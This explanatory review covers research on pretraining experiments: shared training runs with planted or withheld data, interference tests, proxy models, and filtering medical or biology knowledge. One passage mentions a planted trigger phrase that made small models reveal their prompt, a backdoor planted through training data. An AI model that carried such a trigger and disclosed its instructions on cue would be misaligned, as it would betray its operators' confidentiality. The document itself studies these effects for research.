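A model's general ability can stay the same while one experiment changes the result of another. Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i in a run that includes the set of experiments S. Bordt and Pawelczyk call a group of experiments independent if, for every experiment i and every set T of the others,

Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T)

This means that an experiment gives the same results, apart from random variation, whether it is the only one in a training run or shares the run with any of the others. Checking this directly would be very expensive, because ten experiments have 1,024 possible combinations and each would need its own training run.

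The researchers instead propose a test that takes little compute, to be done before the main run. They continue pretraining a partly trained model for 100 steps, replacing about 1% of the text with data from one experiment. They then measure the outcomes of all the experiments, including those whose data the model has not trained on. Repeating this for each experiment produces a table of how much each one affects its own outcome and the others'. A final row shows the outcomes when they insert the data from all the experiments at once.

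The researchers first checked that the test could detect interference by trying it on benchmarks they expected to be related. Training a model on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised its score on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant effect of one of their own experiments on another. The results were similar for a model at a much later stage of training and for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

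Wei and colleagues used a more direct check that took more compute. Their planted texts relate to three areas: copyright, privacy and benchmark contamination. They trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, each with the texts from only one area, and compared them with the model that had all three. The results matched in every area. Because each of these "interference models" went through a complete pretraining run, they come much closer to testing the definition above than 100 extra steps can. Together they took about 3,400 A100-hours, less than half the compute needed to train one 8-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text.

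The comparison can't detect interference within an area, and there is some evidence that such interference occurs. WinoGrande, one of the planted benchmarks, contains pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. Wei and colleagues planted only one question from each pair. Their models did worse on the other question than on questions from pairs they had not seen at all, presumably because they gave the answer they had memorised for the planted question. Planted facts can therefore change a model's answers about facts meant to serve as controls. If planting lowers the control group's score, the difference between the groups overstates what the model learned.

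### Why derivation experiments are hard to combine

Experiments on derivation depend on facts combining, which a shared run is supposed to avoid. Suppose two teams plant facts in the same model. One team studies how models learn comparisons and plants the fact that the Quennet Bridge and the Sarrow Lighthouse opened in the same year. The other studies dates and plants the fact that the lighthouse opened in 1846. Neither team planted the bridge's opening year, but the model can derive it from the two facts.

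The test by continual pretraining could miss this problem. In this invented example, the outcome is how often the model gives the right year for bridges like this one:

| Data inserted | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | – |
| First team's facts | 5% | 0 points |
| Second team's facts | 5% | 0 points |
| Both teams' facts | 35% | 30 points |

Each team's data has no effect without the other's, so the two experiments look independent when researchers test them one at a time. The interaction can appear only in the row with all the data, and with ten experiments in that row, the researchers wouldn't know which ones were responsible. Even there it might not appear, because 100 steps may be too few for the model to learn both premises well enough to combine them. Bordt and Pawelczyk acknowledge that experiments could interact in complex ways and present their method as a test for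 common forms of dependence.

Another group of researchers designed the "ordinary replacements" experiment without knowing the details of the other experiments in the run. That was reasonable because the experiment only swaps one piece of ordinary text for another. Teams that plant facts for a model to draw conclusions from would have to compare their texts, preferably by working out everything that follows from all the planted facts together. If each team invents its own people and places, they are unlikely to give away one another's conclusions by accident.

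Even when teams use different names, practice at reasoning can carry over from one team's facts to another's. The worked solutions in the mathematical experiment, for example, might make a model better at combining facts about bridges. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against combining experiments that target similar behaviour. For an experiment on derivation, that probably rules out sharing a run with anything that teaches multi-step reasoning. An experiment on watermarks would be much safer to include.

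Removing a whole subject is also hard to combine with other experiments. The strong filter used for the *Deep Ignorance* models deleted more than 8% of the documents, far more than all ten experiments in the shared run changed together. Any other experiment in such a run would be done on a model that knows little biology, so its results might not hold for an ordinary model.

### Repeating only part of the training

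A cheaper option is to continue pretraining a partly trained model on altered data. Bordt and Pawelczyk released software that does this with OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Training their 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps would take about three H100-hours at the speed of the main run and cost less than $10. Planting a fact ten times at intervals of 100 steps, as Chang and colleagues did, would take about 30 H100-hours.

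The amount of planted text matters in such a short run. When Bordt and Pawelczyk changed only 0.001% of the tokens, they generally saw no effect. Changing 0.1% raised accuracy on the easiest mathematical problems by 20 points. At 5%, the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A sudden change in the data can make training unstable, so researchers can't make up for a short run by planting unlimited text.

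Continual pretraining can test what a model does with new premises, but not what the model would have been like without an old fact. Removing a fact from the next 100 steps has almost no effect if the model has already trained on it many times. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore had to leave their verbatim experiment, which depends on certain passages being absent throughout training, out of their test for interference. As in the fine-tuning experiments on derivation, the model can also use everything it learned earlier when it reasons from the new premises. But OLMo's training data is public, so researchers can at least search it for other ways the model could have reached the answer.

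Changing only the annealing stage is a compromise between continual pretraining and a full run. Annealing a *Deep Ignorance* model takes about 1,400 GPU-hours, so all four arms of the crossed design, with three models each, would take about 17,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than one full run. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, this would cost $43,000, compared with $470,000 for training all twelve models in full.

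This is probably the best value for planting premises, because the model trains on billions of tokens of ordinary text along with them. But models better remember facts they see late in training, so the results may overstate how often a model could derive something from premises spread throughout its training. The 12 models would also share their first 500 billion tokens and the weights learned from them. Repeating the annealing stage shows how much the results vary from that point on, but not whether a different pretrained model could combine the premises.

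For withheld facts, changing only the annealing data is much less reliable, because the model may have learned the facts earlier. It could still work for facts that appear almost entirely in scientific papers, which are concentrated in this stage. *Deep Ignorance* didn't test this, because its models were filtered in either both stages or neither. Outsiders could test it for about $3,600 by training the unfiltered model from before annealing on filtered annealing data. If that model did nearly as badly on the biology questions as the models filtered in both stages, researchers could withhold similar facts at a tenth of the usual cost.

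## Can small models stand in for large ones?

Training a language model with 57 million parameters takes about 175 times less computation than training one with 760 million, if the amount of text grows with the model. Researchers who can't afford to train several large matched models could train many small ones as proxies, to predict how a change in the data would affect a large model. Proxies are fairly good at predicting which of two corpora will produce a better model, but much worse at showing whether a large model could derive a withheld fact.

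### What does a proxy have to predict?

Researchers may want a proxy to predict the size of an effect, its direction, or only the order of several datasets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they try three filters on a small model and a large one and measure how many points each filter takes off the score:

| Filter | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 4 |
| Medium | 1 | 11 |
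| Broad | 3 | 30 |

The filters' effects in the small model are in the right order but all the wrong size. The narrow filter shows no effect there, so the small model can't be used to predict the direction of that filter's effect in the large one. Order is usually the easiest to predict, since a proxy can shrink or stretch every effect without changing their order. Size is the hardest, because the proxy has to respond to the data as strongly as the large model does.

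A test of derivation has to measure whether the filtered model itself scores above chance. A proxy could rank ten filters correctly by tiny differences in the probability it gives to the right answers, yet answer no better than chance whichever filter was used.

### Ranking datasets

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well small training runs rank datasets. The study trained 1,050 models, using 25 corpora with different sources and filters, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. For every pair of corpora, it used the small models' results to predict which corpus would give better benchmark scores at 1 billion parameters. Predictions from 150-million-parameter models were right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and took roughly 2% of the computation needed at the larger size.

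The results varied a lot by benchmark. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, small runs ranked the corpora well with 100,000 times less computation than the large ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that ranked the corpora better than guessing were partly trained versions of the largest ones. A benchmark is easier to predict when the corpora produce widely different scores and repeated runs produce similar ones. Even at 1 billion parameters, scores from runs on the same corpus had a standard deviation of up to 2 points.

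Small models often ranked the corpora better when the researchers scored them by the probability they assigned to the correct answer instead of by accuracy. On the programming exercises in MBPP and HumanEval, this raised the share of correct decisions from about chance to 80%. On two mathematics benchmarks, it didn't help until the researchers scored the large models by probability too. The large models may have solved too few problems for their accuracy to rank the corpora. Bordt and Pawelczyk report that a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model solved only 2.4% of the school word problems in GSM8K, one of the two benchmarks.

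In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets, such as text from a single source or text selected to help with a particular task, and compared their losses. Datasets that gave the 57-million-parameter models higher losses generally gave the largest models higher losses too. This was true even on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where the small models' answers were no better than guesses. The 40-million-parameter models were less reliable predictors of the largest models' losses on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two of the six test sets, both of which ask for specific facts.

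Small and large models can agree on a test set overall but differ on individual questions. The 57-million-parameter models tracked the large ones on most individual HellaSwag questions, but did so less well on SQuAD. Khaddaj and colleagues also used proxies to choose individual training examples for a 760-million-parameter model. Every proxy they tried chose better than random selection, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used only a quarter of the large model's computation. Withholding one fact also involves a small change to the data and perhaps a handful of questions, so the good results for whole corpora may overstate how well small models can stand in for large ones in these experiments.

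Rankings can also depend on the training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web corpus and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original corpus came out ahead at one learning rate, and the stricter version came out ahead at a slightly higher one. To explain this, they approximate how much a single training step changes the loss on a test set:

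change in loss ≈ −ηa + ½η²c

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well learning from the training text also improves predictions of the test text, and c measures how much of that gain a large step loses. Suppose corpus A has a = 1 and c = 10, and corpus B has a = 0.8 and c = 4. With η = 0.01, A lowers the loss more than B does (0.0095 versus 0.0078), but with η = 0.1, B lowers it more (0.06 versus 0.05).

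The researchers' solution is to train proxies with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. The proxies' ranking of 23 datasets had a rank correlation above 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match) with the ranking from 1-billion-parameter models whose settings the researchers had tuned separately for each dataset.

This solution looks badly suited to derivation. At a very low learning rate, the ranking depends mostly on a, which Wang, Wu and colleagues describe as a measure of how similar the training and test text are from the model's perspective. A sentence that gives the year the Quennet Bridge opened is very similar to a question about that year, but a sentence about the Sarrow Lighthouse is not. Such a proxy would probably respond much more to the stated conclusion than to the premises, and it might never learn the premises well enough to combine them.

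### Recall and reasoning at different sizes

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated their shared run at 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters, with the same experimental changes to the data as in the 1.5-billion-parameter run. Even the smallest model answered some questions about the planted entities, though less accurately than the larger ones, and the planted trigger phrase made the smallest model reveal its prompt too. Planted benchmark answers raised scores more in larger models. Results from a small proxy would therefore have shown that models can recall planted text, but would have understated how well larger models do it.

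The results were different for the mathematical problems. Each problem defines some quantities in terms of others, and the model has to write out a solution step by step. Practice problems made up 0.09% of the training data. The 179-million-parameter model did badly on even the simplest test problems, while all the larger ones learned to solve some. This table shows the percentage of test problems solved by the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by the original OLMo 2 model, which hadn't trained on the practice problems.

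| Steps needed | With practice | Without practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6 | 39.2 |
| 2 | 78.9 | 16.4 |
| 5 | 51.5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 4.8 |

Guessing would give 4.3%, because there are 23 possible answers.

Accuracy on long problems can rise suddenly even if the underlying skill improves gradually. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. Raising p from 60% to 90% raises success on ten-step problems from 0.6% to 35%. The real model's score on two-step problems implies a p of about 89%, which would give 31% on ten-step problems. It scored lower than that, so each step probably gets harder in a longer problem. Recalling a fact takes fewer steps, which may be why recall declines more gradually as models shrink.

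The point at which reasoning appears depends on the training data as well as the number of parameters, so 546 million is not a general threshold. The 546-million-parameter model did better with practice than the 1.5-billion-parameter model did without it. GPT-2 models that other researchers had trained only on these problems did better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model did with practice.

Proxies usually train on less text too. Glarou and Jaggi used about 20 tokens per parameter, so their 113-million-parameter model trained on about nine times less text than their 1.03-billion-parameter one. A premise that occurred nine times in the larger model's data would occur about once in the smaller model's. If researchers planted nine copies in both, the copies would be closer together in the smaller corpus, and Wei and colleagues found that closer spacing makes planted text easier to remember.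 A small run therefore can't match both the number of copies in a larger run and their spacing.

### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters after filtering out medical text. They measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computation used by the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

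For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold from filtering documents and more than 7,000-fold from replacing individual medical tokens with placeholders. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

The estimated 7,000-fold slowdown is probably rough. The amount of training text grew with model size, so the smallest unfiltered model used about 870 times less computation than the largest. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 21 million parameters, well below the smallest in the study, so the estimate seems to rely on extrapolating beyond the measured range. It still supports the weaker conclusion that the slowdown from token filtering is very large.

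Glarou and Jaggi instead compared the filtered and unfiltered models' loss on the correct answers to medical questions. The loss is higher when a model gives those answers less probability. The next table shows how much higher the filtered models' loss was.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 |
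| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 |

By this measure, document filtering had about the same effect at every model size. Token filtering had a larger effect on larger models, but the largest model's filter removed 20% of tokens instead of 15%, which probably explains part of the final increase.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the same gap in loss can correspond to a larger slowdown in a larger model. As models grow, each further reduction in loss takes more computation. As an invented example, suppose ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 0.5 for small models but only 0.25 for large ones. If filtering raises the loss by 0.5, the slowdown is then tenfold for a small model and a hundredfold for a large one.

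A small model in either study would have correctly shown the direction of the effect, since filtering made models worse at medicine at every size, but predicting how much worse a large model would get would have required further assumptions. Medical question benchmarks would not have helped, because Rathi and Radford found that even their unfiltered models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for those benchmarks to show whether filtering worked.

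The researchers also warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a withheld subject from the few documents the filter misses, or from a few examples in its prompt. A model that reasons well might also work out some of the withheld medical knowledge from the biology left in its training data. Experiments on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters can't rule out either possibility, so the researchers call for tests on models with more than 7 billion.

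### Why success is more informative than failure

If a small model derives a withheld fact, and the researchers have ruled out leakage and guessing, the remaining data must be enough to derive it. A larger model trained on the same data could probably derive it too. If the small model fails, the data may still be enough. The small model may have failed to learn one of the premises, or learned them all but been unable to combine them. A larger model might be able to learn the premises and combine them.

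An invented example shows how unequal the two results are. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that the remaining data are sufficient to derive a fact. When the data are sufficient, a small model gives the right answer 10% of the time and a strong model 80% of the time. When they aren't, either model still gives it 1% of the time because of an undetected leak. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the data are sufficient after each result:

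| | If the model succeeds | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 91% | 48% |
| Strong model | 99% | 17% |

The small model's failure lowers the probability by only 2 points, so it would be a serious mistake for a developer to take it as evidence that a larger model couldn't derive the fact. The small model's success is much better evidence, but the risk of a leak matters more than it does for the strong model. If leaks produced a correct answer 10% of the time instead of 1%, the small model's success would provide no evidence.

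A small model's poor reasoning can help researchers test a filter. If the model can hardly combine facts but reliably states a withheld one, the most likely explanation is that the filter missed a copy. Small models also recall some planted facts, so researchers can use them to detect leaks that occur often enough. Small models are therefore better suited to testing whether a filter removed a fact than to testing whether anyone could derive it.

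Wei and colleagues found that larger models need fewer copies of a text to memorise it, so a small model can fail to reveal a leak that would matter at a larger size. Researchers could measure how many copies the small model needs by planting invented facts in the same run, each repeated a different number of times. If the model recalls only those with 16 or more copies, its failure to recall a withheld fact doesn't rule out a leak of four copies. For a fair comparison, the planted facts would need to resemble the withheld one in wording and position in the training data.

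### Can researchers make a failure more informative?

Researchers can train models of several sizes and extrapolate. The smaller models add little computation. If the amount of text shrinks in proportion to the model, halving the parameters cuts the computation to a quarter, so all the successively halved models together use at most a third as much as the largest one.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this approach for ranking corpora, and none did better than a single size using the same amount of computation. Their basic version predicts a model's loss L from its computation C, and then its accuracy from its loss:

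L = A / C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the small models' results. The second equation describes an S-shaped curve in which accuracy starts near chance, rises, and then levels off. If every small model is still at chance, the results fit a curve that starts to rise at the next size just as well as one that stays flat for much longer. In the shared run, results from models of up to 179 million parameters would have given little reason to expect the mathematical reasoning that appeared at 546 million.

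Extrapolation is more likely to work if the small models already succeed at parts of the task. Researchers could separately measure how often a model recalls each premise and how often it combines two premises given in its prompt, then track how both rates change with model size. They would still have to check the prediction against at least one larger model, because a model that can do each part may still fail at the whole task.

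Researchers can also let the model reason for longer during testing. This needs no new training run, and writing out the steps greatly helped the models in the studies by Allen-Zhu and Li and by Balesni and colleagues. Researchers should therefore try it before they conclude that a model can't derive a fact.

Longer reasoning can't supply a premise the model never learned, and it gives a weak model more chances to make a mistake. The models in Bordt and Pawelczyk's mathematical experiment wrote out their steps, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model still failed on most of the longer problems. Allowing many attempts can also let a model succeed by chance. If a bridge could have opened in any of 20 years, 100 random guesses will include the right year 99.4% of the time. Researchers should score the model's most common answer and use the same number of attempts in every arm.

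Training the model to reason about unrelated subjects helps more, because it addresses the weakness directly. In the mathematical experiment, even a small amount of practice made up for a large difference in model size, at least on problems of the same kind. Practice can also carry over to other subjects, as it did from the fictional puzzles in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, so a filtered model might learn to combine premises about medicine by practising with premises about bridges and lighthouses.

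As with instruction tuning, every arm needs the same reasoning training, on material that excludes the withheld subject. The result would show what a model can derive after that training, which is the more relevant question for a developer whose models will receive it anyway.

Rathi and Radford further trained their filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions and ordinary conversations. The models still scored around chance on two medical exams, while their scores on subjects outside biology and medicine didn't noticeably fall. In conversation, one model generated the false claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. This suggests that learning how to answer questions doesn't restore knowledge of a withheld subject. It is weak evidence about whether models can derive withheld facts, because the training taught them to answer questions and follow instructions, not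 to work through long chains of inference.

Researchers could also put the premises in a much stronger model's prompt to test whether they are sufficient, apart from whether a small model can use them. If the strong model repeatedly fails, the premises may be incomplete or the inference may be very hard. If it succeeds by using the premises, the small model's failure probably came from its own limitations.

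It is hard to check whether a strong model has inferred a real fact from premises or recalled it, because the fact may be in the model's own training data. Suppose researchers remove a medical fact from a small model's corpus, find the premises that remain, and give them to a commercial model. The commercial model has probably read the fact many times, so it could recall the answer and then write a convincing argument from the premises. The researchers filtered the corpus so that they would know what the model had read, and they lose that knowledge when they switch to a model whose training data they can't inspect. A strong model with public training data would be better, but they would have to search all of that data for the fact.

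Invented facts largely avoid this problem. The claim that the Quennet Bridge opened in 1846 is unlikely to be in any model's training data already, and researchers can change the date to 1851 and check whether the model's answer changes too. This is harder with real science, where a false premise may contradict much of what the model has already learned.

Even then, the prompt makes the task easier than deriving the fact from a corpus. Someone has already picked the two relevant sentences out of billions, which may be the hardest part of the derivation. Researchers could make the test more realistic by hiding the premises among hundreds of irrelevant documents, or by giving the model a search tool that covers only the filtered corpus. A failure would then be harder to interpret, since the model might have missed a premise, but researchers could check the documents it opened to see whether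 it had found them all.
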